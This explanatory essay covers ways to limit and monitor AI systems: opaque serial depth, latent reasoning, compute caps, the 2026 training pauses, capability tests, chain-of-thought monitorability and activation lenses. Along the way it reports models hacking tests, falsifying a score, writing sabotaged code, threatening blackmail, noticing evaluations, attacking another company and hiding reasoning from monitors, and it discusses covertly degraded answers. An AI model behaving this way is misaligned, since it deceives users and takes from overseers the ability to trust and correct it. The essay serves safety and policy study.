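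A network's depth is the length of its longest chain of simple operations, each on one or two numbers. Adding four numbers takes two rounds, because a computer can add two pairs at the same time and then add the results. Adding $n$ numbers takes about $\log_2 n$ rounds. The paper's small example is a network with one input, two hidden layers of four units each, and one output. The first layer takes 2 rounds, the second 4 and the output 3, so the depth is 9. For Google's Gemma 3 models, the paper gives upper bounds on the depth that range from 4,490 to 11,662.

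Sheffield, Westover and colleagues (2026), in *An Operationalization of Opaque Serial Depth*, give a rough formula for a standard transformer:

$$\text{depth} \approx L\,\big(4\lceil \log_2 d \rceil + \lceil \log_2 S \rceil + 17\big).$$

$L$ is the number of layers, $d$ is the number of activations per token in each layer, and $S$ is the number of tokens in the text. A model with 100 layers and 8,192 activations per token, processing a text of 131,072 tokens, has a depth of $100 \times (52 + 17 + 17) = 8{,}600$. Making the text eight times as long raises the depth only to 8,900. Since depth depends mostly on the number of layers, it has grown slowly, and Sheffield and colleagues find no open model with written reasoning whose depth is above 17,000.

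Other architectures can go much deeper. In this table, $R$ is the number of reasoning steps, and the formulas leave out constant factors.

| Design | Growth of opaque serial depth |
|---|---|
| Standard transformer | $L(\log S + \log d)$ |
| Recurrent network | $(L + S)\log d$ |
| Transformer that feeds its hidden states back instead of text | $L R\,(\log S + \log d)$ |
| Model that stores and rereads activations across sessions | No limit from the architecture |

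If our 100-layer model took 5,000 reasoning steps in its hidden states, which is called *latent reasoning*, its opaque depth would be about 43 million instead of 8,600. A ban on self-modification would allow this because the model's code stays fixed.

Developers have practical reasons to want latent reasoning. A token from a vocabulary of 131,072 carries at most 17 bits, while 2,048 activations of 16 bits each have room for about 33,000. Wang, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Full-bandwidth Transformer*, therefore return both the last token and the top layer's activations to the bottom of the network. The next input is

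$$(W_H h_{t-1}) \odot \sigma(W_G e_t),$$

where $h_{t-1}$ is the list of activations and $e_t$ represents the token. The function $\sigma$ produces numbers between 0 and 1, and $\odot$ multiplies two lists entry by entry, so the token controls how much of each activation signal gets through.

Models of this kind with a billion weights matched or approached standard models trained on about 1.5 times as much text. Generating each token took less than 1% more computation, and the models often wrote shorter reasoning. Such feedback usually forces training to go through a text one position at a time. Wang and colleagues avoid this by using two or three parallel passes over the whole text, only late in training.

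They say that their design adds no serial depth when the model generates text, because generating $T$ tokens takes on the order of $TL$ steps either way. This is right about total depth, but in a standard transformer the chain of computation has to pass through a written token after every $L$ layers, whereas in their design it can run entirely through activations. Sheffield and colleagues therefore count the design's opaque depth as far higher. A cap on opaque depth would rule out the design, along with its savings in data. On this evidence those savings are modest, though perhaps large enough to tempt a company that is behind to use the design anyway.

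Recurrence can also happen within a single token. Geiping, McLeish and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling up Test-Time Compute with Latent Reasoning*, trained a model that repeats a block of layers and can repeat it more times for harder problems. *LoopCoder-v2* (2026) notes that this model has 3.5 billion weights and, with up to 50 loops, uses about as much computation as a model with 50 billion. Each loop is another pass through the block, so the delay grows with the number of loops, as does memory use in standard implementations. A developer can cap the loops by setting one number in the code, but can raise the cap just as easily.

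Any such cap needs a rule about what counts as readable. Google's DiffusionGemma drafts many tokens at once and revises them over several passes. Engels, McDougall and colleagues (2026) calculate in *How Transparent is DiffusionGemma?* that the model is 28.6 times as deep as the matching Gemma 4 model if people can't read its intermediate states, but only 1.1 times as deep if they can.

Sheffield and colleagues suggest a rule that a company or regulator could apply before training. A token counts as readable if the model learned its meaning from human-made material, and if developers haven't added new kinds of output or changed the model to treat tokens as some other kind of data. They deliberately exclude the effects of ordinary later training, so a model could score well even after its written reasoning became gibberish. The rule is better suited to limiting architectures than to checking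 whether anyone can follow a particular model's reasoning.

Outsiders usually can't do the calculation for the leading models, because companies keep their architectures secret. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has said that the depth of GPT-6 Astra is within a factor of two of GPT-4's. Sheffield and colleagues point out that OpenAI's models just before Astra may have been shallower than GPT-4, so Astra could still be two or three times as deep as those models.

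### Written reasoning, memory and tools

A cap on the length of written reasoning limits how many passes through the network a model can chain together. If our 100-layer model may write only 500 tokens instead of 5,000, it can do only a tenth as many steps in sequence. It will fail on some long problems it could otherwise have solved, including harmless ones. The cap also gives developers a reason to fit more reasoning into each pass. In 2024, Deng and colleagues trained models to do this by gradually removing written steps. Limiting the text can therefore shift reasoning into computation that people can't read, unless opaque depth is capped too.

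External memory weakens a limit on how much a model can compute in one session. A model that may write 5,000 tokens at a time can save its notes and continue later, and after 1,000 sessions it has written five million. If the notes are ordinary text, people can still read every step. If the model saves activations, each session can build on unreadable results from the last, as Brown-Cohen and colleagues warn. Banning lasting memory would prevent both kinds of accumulation, but a frozen model would lose its main way of learning from experience.

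Tools leave an even bigger gap in limits on a model's computation. A model can write a ten-line program in a couple of hundred tokens, and an ordinary processor can then carry out billions of steps per second. Sheffield and colleagues don't count a computer the model uses as part of the AI system, so none of this work adds to the system's opaque depth. Engineers would have to limit the tools' processor time, storage and network access separately, which would make the model much less useful for programming and research.

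### Training compute and running compute

Most legal proposals limit the total number of arithmetic operations in training, because people can estimate that number in advance and performing many operations requires expensive hardware. The European Union's AI Act of 2024 presumes that a general-purpose model has "high-impact capabilities" if its training took more than $10^{25}$ operations. A company may exceed this threshold, but it then has to test the model, assess and reduce serious risks, report serious incidents and protect the model from theft. It may also argue that its model doesn't pose such risks.

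*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) proposes a treaty that would prohibit training runs above $10^{24}$ operations and monitor those above $10^{22}$. The cap is slightly below what had been used to train some leading models by August 2025, such as DeepSeek-V3 with $3 \times 10^{24}$. The treaty would also prohibit more than $10^{23}$ operations of further training on existing models. Many of those models are already public, so governments can't stop people from using them, but they might stop people from changing them much. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025) lists similar proposals, including a limit of $10^{24}$ from Trager and others and one of $10^{25}$ from the campaign group PauseAI.

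A cap of $10^{24}$ operations would allow roughly 91 billion weights and 1.8 trillion training tokens, assuming six operations per weight for every token and the common rule of thumb of 20 tokens per weight. A fixed learner could still add to its external memory after reaching the cap, but it couldn't keep updating its weights. At $10^{18}$ operations per second, continual training would reach the cap in under 12 days.

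A training cap doesn't limit how much people use the finished model. Generating a token takes about two operations per weight, so a copy of our 91-billion-weight model writing 50 tokens per second needs about $9 \times 10^{12}$ operations per second. If a company trained it in 100 days, the same hardware could in principle run more than 12,000 copies at that speed. (Real systems would manage fewer, since generating text uses chips less efficiently than training does.)

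A cap on the compute used to run models would limit the number of copies and their speed, which matters if the danger comes from thousands of agents working together. It wouldn't stop a few copies from working on a problem for a long time. It would also restrict ordinary users, whose requests use the same hardware, and would be hard to enforce on public models that run on a handful of chips. But capping only training compute would encourage developers to use more compute when the model runs, as Geiping and colleagues did with their looped model.

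### How better code erodes a cap

A limit on operations stays the same while people learn to do more with each operation. If the compute needed for a given capability falls by a factor of $g$ each year, then after $t$ years the requirement has fallen from $C_0$ to

$$C(t) = \frac{C_0}{g^{\,t}}.$$

Ho and colleagues estimated that the computation needed to reach a given capability in language models fell by a factor of 3 each year up to 2023. At that rate, a capability that took $10^{25}$ operations would take $10^{25}/27$, or about $3.7 \times 10^{23}$, three years later. A developer could then match a model that had triggered the European presumption while staying under the treaty's cap.

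The table shows how soon people could train the equivalent of DeepSeek-V3 within the treaty's limits, under three of the estimates of algorithmic progress from the research on scaling.

| Yearly gain from algorithms | Time until it fits under the $10^{24}$ cap | Time until it escapes monitoring at $10^{22}$ |
|---|---|---|
| 3× | 1 year | 5.2 years |
| 10× | 6 months | 2.5 years |
| 20× | 4 months | 1.9 years |

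Sixteen of Nvidia's H100 chips would take about a week to perform $10^{22}$ operations, according to the treaty proposal. The faster rates of algorithmic progress may matter more for a cap than for the frontier, because a cap erodes as developers learn to match existing capabilities with less compute. However, a cap would probably slow this erosion, since distillation and testing new code have both relied on large amounts of compute. The treaty would also restrict research on better algorithms, but such research is harder to detect than a large data center.

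A cap on training computation would limit a truly fixed learner much more effectively than it would limit the field as a whole, because the learner would not benefit from new algorithms. It could still become a little more capable under the cap, because people could keep improving its data.

Governments could lower the cap to keep up. Another treaty, proposed by Miotti and Wasil, would have its members meet at least once a year to review the threshold, and the AI Act lets the European Commission change its threshold as algorithms improve. But if algorithmic efficiency grows 3× a year, a cap of $10^{24}$ would have to fall to about $4 \times 10^{21}$ within five years to hold capability constant. The same 16 chips could perform that much computation in about three days, so the rules would begin to cover small companies and university laboratories.

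AI systems that improve the code could make a limit on computation weaken faster by reducing the compute needed. UNN's *Anthropic took a "pause" and postponed training a new AI model* (2026) reports that the evaluation organization METR found that AI help makes Anthropic's models improve nearly twice as fast. If AI help doubled the pace of algorithmic progress everywhere, the yearly efficiency gain would rise from 3× to 9×, and the compute needed would fall from $10^{25}$ to about $1.4 \times 10^{22}$ in three years.

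A new kind of algorithm could suddenly make the cap irrelevant. Byrnes guesses that his brain-like learner would take a couple of weeks to train. On one gaming graphics card, assuming $10^{14}$ operations per second, that is about $10^{20}$ operations, a hundredth of the amount at which the treaty's monitoring begins. His guess may well be far too low, but if it is right, the cap would not prevent the training.

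### The training pauses of 2026

OpenAI and Anthropic both stopped some of their own training in 2026. Their pauses show how companies limit computation in practice.

| Company and period | Trigger | What stopped | Duration |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, summer | An attack by its agents on the AI company Hugging Face, and signs that Astra might be critically dangerous in cybersecurity | Reinforcement learning on the latest models meant for release | Two weeks, longer for some runs |
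| OpenAI, September | A research model got limited internet access through a configuration error | Reinforcement learning and internal use of its most capable models | 11 days, until October 1 |
| Anthropic, from November | No incident; the company wanted better security and alignment first | Pretraining of its next model | At least six weeks, until January or later |

The first pause was selective. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) reports that the company also stopped its most advanced models from running in research clusters where they could execute code or use tools with internet access, then let these jobs resume one by one as it secured them. Smaller training runs continued while the largest planned run stayed on hold. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that the largest run restarted on August 28, though the company was still holding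 back some smaller experiments on September 1.

The September pause went further, because it covered the internal use of finished models as well as training. The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* quotes the company as saying that both resumed on October 1. Before resuming, OpenAI had teams of agents try to break out of its research environments and fixed the flaws they found. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) adds that the company barred internet access. A tighter limit on tools thus replaced the temporary limit on compute.

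Anthropic's delay was still in effect in early December 2026. *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails* (Lotz, 2026) reports that pretraining will not start until at least January. Chief executive Dario Amodei says the company will extend the delay if its security work isn't good enough by then. *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (UA.News, 2026) reports that smaller-scale research has continued and will make up for part of the lost time. OpenAI's leaders responded by instead proposing flexible limits on how far an AI may surpass people. These limits would cap capability directly, so better code wouldn't erode them, but someone would have to measure superhuman capability reliably.

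These pauses gained time but set no lasting limit on compute. If effective compute grows 15× a year, six weeks of growth is a factor of about 1.37, and Anthropic gives up less than that because its research continues. Amodei still considers the delay substantial. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes his essay, where he writes that the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model* quotes the same essay, where he calls a complete stop "both infeasible and undesirable".

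Anthropic also introduced a limit aimed at using AI to improve code. UNN reports that the company will wait 14 days before it uses any new frontier model to help build later ones. Amodei had recommended 60 to 90 days. The 14-day wait has little effect at the present pace. If building a generation takes 120 days, the wait slows the cycle by about a tenth. It would matter much more if AI systems sped up the work. If they cut the building time to two days, each generation would take 16 days with the wait, eight times as long as without it.

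## Monitoring as a safeguard

Unlike a limit on computation, monitoring requires someone to know what a system has learned. People let the system learn, measure what it can do, and stop it if the results look dangerous.

An engineer can easily check that a fixed learner's code hasn't changed by calculating a checksum, a short number that almost certainly changes if anyone edits the program, and comparing it with the original every day. The check would keep passing while the network went from random weights to playing chess better than any person. Most of what a monitor needs to detect is in the program the network has learned, which an engineer can't know from the learning algorithm alone.

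Suppose a company runs a fixed learner for a year. The learner might pass a capability limit the company had set, such as the ability to finish a month-long programming project alone. Training might produce a learned program that itself learns or plans, so the system's behavior could change within an afternoon even with frozen weights. The system might also start to write tools or help design successors, and these could gain capabilities that tests of the original model would miss. All of this could happen in the kind of system the KANSI proposal recommends, one built from known algorithms.

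### What no general procedure can decide

An ideal monitor would examine a program before it ran and report what it was going to do. *Rice's theorem*, which the logician Henry Rice published in 1953, rules out such a monitor for programs in general. If a property depends only on what a program computes, and some programs have it while others don't, then no procedure can correctly decide for every program whether it has that property. The theorem doesn't cover questions about a program's text, such as whether it has more than 1,000 lines, or about a limited run, such as whether it stops within a million steps.

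Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues (2016), in *Superintelligence cannot be contained*, apply this kind of reasoning to dangerous AI. They state Rice's theorem too broadly, as if it covered every property of a program, but their main proof doesn't depend on it. Suppose a procedure $\mathrm{Harm}(R, D)$ could always tell whether running program $R$ on input $D$ would harm people. For any program $T$ and input $I$, we can write a new program, *HaltHarm*, that does two things:

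1. It runs $T$ on $I$ without affecting the outside world.
2. If $T$ stops, it runs a routine that harms people.

HaltHarm is harmful exactly when $T$ stops, so

$$\mathrm{Harm}(\mathrm{HaltHarm}, (T, I)) = \text{yes} \iff T \text{ halts on } I.$$

The procedure would therefore solve the halting problem, which is impossible, so the procedure can't exist. The proof applies equally to fixed and self-modifying programs, so banning self-modification wouldn't make the procedure possible.

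Alfonseca and colleagues conclude that nobody can contain a superintelligence, where containment means stopping the machine whenever it would do harm and letting it run whenever it wouldn't. A safety check can be less exact and block some harmless programs too. For example, a cautious checker could reject HaltHarm just because it contains a harmful routine, whether or not that routine would ever run.

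One of their own examples also shows how much people can do without a general procedure. A *busy beaver* is a Turing machine that leaves the most marks on its tape before stopping, of any machine with the same number of states. No procedure can identify busy beavers of every size. In 2016, the best known five-state machine left 4,098 marks after 47,176,870 steps, and about 40 other machines were still unresolved. An online collaboration called the Busy Beaver Challenge settled the remaining cases in 2024 and proved that the record stands. The six-state case is still open and looks far harder.

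Engineers can also prove that certain restricted kinds of program behave correctly, as they do for some train-scheduling software. Alfonseca and colleagues argue that this won't work for a superintelligence, which would use a general-purpose programming language and take the state of the world as its input. This is a good practical objection. A language model with a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens has $10^{500}$ possible 100-token inputs, and nobody has a formal definition of harm to check them against. But the problem is hard because it is large and vague, not because it is undecidable, since a single pass through a transformer always finishes.

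People can also watch a program while it runs. It may be impossible to predict whether a program will ever delete a certain file, but an operating system can check each deletion when the program requests it. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes similar checks on a much less predictable system. Automated monitors check all of the company's internal use of Astra with tools and alert staff who can stop the work. Any monitor can fail, so the protection it gives depends on the quality of its information.

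### Capability tests

The simplest way to find out whether a system has passed a threshold is to test it. METR estimates a model's *time horizon*, the length of task, measured by how long a skilled person takes, that the model completes half the time. It fits a curve to the model's successes and failures. If $H$ is the time horizon and $t$ is the length of a task, the chance of success is

$$p(t) = \sigma\big(b\,\log_2(H/t)\big),$$

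where $\sigma$ is the S-shaped function used for test scores and $b$ describes how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* lists these values, with 95% confidence intervals in brackets:

| Model | Length of task completed 50% of the time | Length completed 80% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 (November 2025) | 4.9 hours (2.7–10.4) | 49 minutes (21–105) |
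| GPT-5.2 (December 2025) | 5.9 hours (3.3–13.6) | 66 minutes (32–132) |
| Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) | 12.0 hours (5.3–60.6) | 70 minutes (27–170) |

The first measure more than doubled from Opus 4.5 to Opus 4.6, while the second rose by less than half, so a company that set a threshold would have to specify which measure it was using. The uncertainty is also large. If horizons double every four months, the interval for Opus 4.6's 50% horizon covers about 14 months of progress.

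By 2026, the best models had reached the ceiling of METR's tests. METR considers time-horizon estimates above 16 hours unreliable with its current tasks, and in May it listed an early version of Claude Mythos Preview at 16 hours or more. When a model solves nearly every task, a horizon of 20 hours and one of 200 hours produce almost the same results. For Opus 4.6, the curve implies a success rate of about 33% on a 40-hour task, but the tests can't reliably confirm that rate.

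Suppose the dangerous level is 40 hours. At one doubling every four months, a model at exactly 16 hours would reach it in a little over five months, so a result of "at least 16 hours" gives at most that much warning, and possibly none. Adding longer tasks would fix this for a while, but people would have to keep making them.

The tests also have to happen often enough to keep their results current. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* warns that METR may measure a model some time after its release, or not at all. On October 6, 2026, the latest update logged on its page was from May 8, although GPT-6 Astra had come out in September. Results would go out of date even faster for a fixed learner that kept updating its weights, because its capability could change without a new release.

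Another problem with behavioral tests is that a model may act differently if it classifies the situation as a test. In a simulation of OpenAI's internal programming work, Astra's reasoning in 9.6% of cases mentioned that it might be under evaluation, compared with 2.8% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Apollo Research, an outside evaluator, found such remarks in 50.6% of Astra's samples at the highest reasoning setting. Partly for this reason, Apollo concluded that the low rates of misbehavior it saw were not substantial evidence for or against Astra's alignment.

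### Written reasoning

A model's chain of thought can show a monitor how the model reached an answer. Korbak, Balesni and colleagues (2025), in *Chain of Thought Monitorability*, give two reasons for this. On hard tasks, a standard transformer has to use the text as working memory. On easier tasks, it may still tend to write its reasoning down. Training on human writing makes the text readable by default.

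Reinforcement learning usually rewards only the final answer, so it doesn't directly train the reasoning to look good. The reasoning may therefore contain things that the answer leaves out. For example, models that exploited a flaw in a test have written "Let's hack" in their reasoning. Reading the chain of thought can also help evaluators notice a faulty test.

Korbak and colleagues warn that this source of information depends on how developers build and train their models. More reinforcement learning may make the written reasoning less like ordinary English, and training it to look acceptable may make it a less accurate record of the model's thinking. Latent reasoning could remove the need for text, unless developers accept a cap on hidden computation. The paper recommends that companies measure *monitorability*, publish the results and use them in decisions. For instance, if monitorability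 falls during training, a company could return to an earlier version of the model.

*A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2025) suggests a method that needs few resources, in which another language model grades the reasoning on *legibility* and *coverage*. Legibility is whether a person can follow the reasoning, and coverage is whether it includes the steps needed to reach the answer.

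OpenAI measures monitorability more directly, with tests that Guan and colleagues developed in 2025. A model does a task, and a second model, the monitor, answers a question about what it did. In one kind of test, the researchers add a hint to the problem and ask the monitor whether the hint influenced the answer. In another, the monitor has to identify the steps the model took, and in a third, it has to predict some property of the result, such as whether a program cheats on its tests. The score is based on the share of true cases that the monitor detects (TPR) and the share of false cases that it correctly rejects (TNR):

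$$\text{g-mean}^2 = \mathrm{TPR} \times \mathrm{TNR}.$$

A monitor that detects 80% of true cases and rejects 90% of false ones scores 0.72. If it flagged every case, it would detect all the true ones but score zero.

Scores generally rise as the chain of thought gets longer, and monitors that can read it do much better than monitors that see only actions and final outputs. This is good evidence that written reasoning adds useful information. But when the monitor reads only the chain of thought, Astra scores lower than GPT-5.6 Sol at most lengths, though the gap narrows for longer ones. Astra scores higher than Sol when the monitor sees only actions, but lower at most lengths when it sees everything. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) states that Astra's monitorability has decreased.

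OpenAI also measured how well models follow instructions about the form of their reasoning, such as writing it only in lowercase letters. Among chains of thought of 750 to 1,250 tokens, Astra followed the instruction in 60.9% of cases, GPT-5.6 Sol in 16.1% and GPT-5.5 in 1.7%. The more a model can control its chain of thought, the less reliable that text is as evidence of how it reached its answer.

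Astra can also do more without writing out its reasoning. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT Time Horizon* estimates that its time horizon without a chain of thought is probably 15 to 40 minutes, though Astra nearly reached the ceiling of these tests too. The same team earlier predicted that models could pass 7 minutes by 2028 and reach 30 minutes by the end of the decade. As this time horizon grows, fewer tasks require written reasoning. This weakens the more dependable of the two reasons to expect that reasoning to contain useful information.

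Astra is a looped transformer, like the model Geiping and colleagues trained. Fortune (2026) reports that several safety experts worried less about Astra than about other companies copying its design and extending it until nobody could follow a model's reasoning. Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project urged OpenAI to lead work on an industry standard. OpenAI is quite confident that the architecture doesn't explain the increase in Astra's control over its reasoning, but hasn't found the cause.

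OpenAI released Astra anyway, mainly because it behaved better than GPT-5.6 Sol in tests. In 54,218 simulated programming tasks, monitors reported 34 serious problems with Astra and 73 with Sol. This is encouraging, but the monitors judged misbehavior partly by reading the chain of thought, so some of the difference may be because Astra's reasoning revealed less. OpenAI says it won't accept a further decline in monitoring beyond some limit, which it hasn't specified, unless it has new ways to show that its models behave well in unfamiliar situations.

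### Internal states

If researchers could read a model's activations, they would depend less on what it writes. In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (July 2026), Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic introduced the *Jacobian lens*, a method for finding patterns of activations that tend to make a model write a particular word, either now or later.

Let $h_{\ell,t}$ be the activations in layer $\ell$ at token $t$. Their effect on the last layer, at the same token or a later one $t'$, is on average

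$$J_\ell = \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{\partial h_{\text{final},t'}}{\partial h_{\ell,t}}\right].$$

Gurnee and colleagues take this average over 1,000 texts, so that it reflects the model's general tendencies and not the details of one passage. They then calculate

$$\mathrm{lens}(h_\ell) = \mathrm{softmax}\big(W_U\,\mathrm{norm}(J_\ell h_\ell)\big).$$

Here, $W_U$ is the part of the model that turns its final activations into a score for each word, and "norm" rescales the numbers. The result is a list of words ranked by score.

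In a simple example from Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026), researchers asked Claude for the number of legs on the animal that spins webs. The word "spider" appeared in neither the question nor the answer, but it showed up in the lens partway through the calculation. When the researchers replaced the pattern for "spider" with the one for "ant", the answer changed from 8 to 6. This shows that the model used the pattern to work out the answer.

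These patterns represent only a few dozen concepts at a time and make up less than a tenth of the model's internal activity. When the researchers removed them, Claude still wrote fluently and scored about the same on multiple-choice questions, but its performance on multi-step reasoning fell almost to zero. In rhyming poems, the rhyme word appeared in the lens at the start of the line, and changing it changed the whole line. The model had therefore learned a form of planning. This structure emerged during training without anyone designing it, so reading all of the training code would not have revealed it.

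The lens has also shown things that a safety test might miss. In one test, Claude Opus 4.6 falsified a performance score, and "manipulation" appeared in the lens as it wrote the false numbers. In another model, which researchers had trained to write subtly sabotaged code, the lens showed "secretly" and "fraud" even when the output looked normal. In a staged blackmail scenario, Claude Sonnet 4.5 behaved well while the lens showed "fake" and "fictional". When researchers suppressed those patterns, the model sometimes threatened blackmail.

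The method is approximate. It identifies only concepts that correspond to a single token, and its results are mostly unreadable in roughly the first third of the layers. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind replicated several of the findings on open models, and Hugging Face's *J-Space* reproduces a small example on an open model. To test leading closed models, outsiders would need the company to give them access to the activations.

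A list of concepts is also far from a full description of the learned program. If a network had learned a better learning rule, the lens might show some of the concepts the network was using but not how the rule worked. The average $J_\ell$ depends on the weights, so researchers would need to recalculate it as a fixed learner kept training.

### What the system is asked to do

A monitor can also examine the requests people send to a system, which could reveal work on successors even when the model's own code and weights never change. Anthropic tried a version of this with Claude Fable 5, released in June 2026. The model's system card, as quoted in Willison (2026), describes limits on help with developing leading language models, such as help with pretraining systems or AI chip design. Anthropic expected the limits to affect about 0.03% of traffic, from fewer than 0.1% of organizations.

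At first, users couldn't tell when the limits applied. The same model would answer, but Anthropic would make it less effective by changing the prompt, its activations or a small part of its weights. Fortune (2026) reports that critics thought this broke a basic expectation that a tool will either do what the user asks or openly refuse. Willison objected to a model silently corrupting its answers to slow research that might conflict with Anthropic's goals.

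The critics had a strong point, because even an accurate filter makes many mistakes when the requests it targets are rare. Suppose 300 out of a million requests concern advanced AI development. If a filter catches all of them but also flags one in a thousand of the other requests, it flags about 1,300 in total, and more than three quarters of those are mistakes. With invisible limits, users flagged by mistake would get worse answers without knowing why, so they couldn't report the error.

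Anthropic apologized within days and made the limits visible. Requests that trigger them now go to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, and the user is told. Willison's *Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have ‘Sabotaged’ AI Researchers Using Claude* (2026) quotes the company's explanation that visible limits take longer to make robust because people can probe them, while invisible ones could be narrower and ready sooner. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *After backlash, Anthropic says its AI will now tell users*, reports that the company also cited national security concerns, such as foreign adversaries using Claude to improve their chips.

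Jeremy Howard, a co-founder of the research group Fast.ai, criticized the limits themselves. He doesn't want to slow AI progress, but he argued that a company that wants to slow recursive self-improvement should stop using its own best model for advanced AI research and let everyone else use it. He said the frontier then couldn't advance, by definition, though another company could use the model to build a better one. He was right that Anthropic's limits applied to its customers and not to its own research.

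This is a large gap if the aim is to detect AI systems helping to build their successors, since AI companies do much of that work themselves. In Anthropic's November 2026 investor presentation, which Willison transcribed, co-founder Tom Brown said that supporting a new type of chip used to take dozens of engineers several months. Claude Mythos got Claude running on AMD's chips in three days, with almost no human help. Monitoring customers' requests would not have detected this work. Anthropic would have had to monitor its own use of the model, and outsiders would have needed access to the company's records to check.
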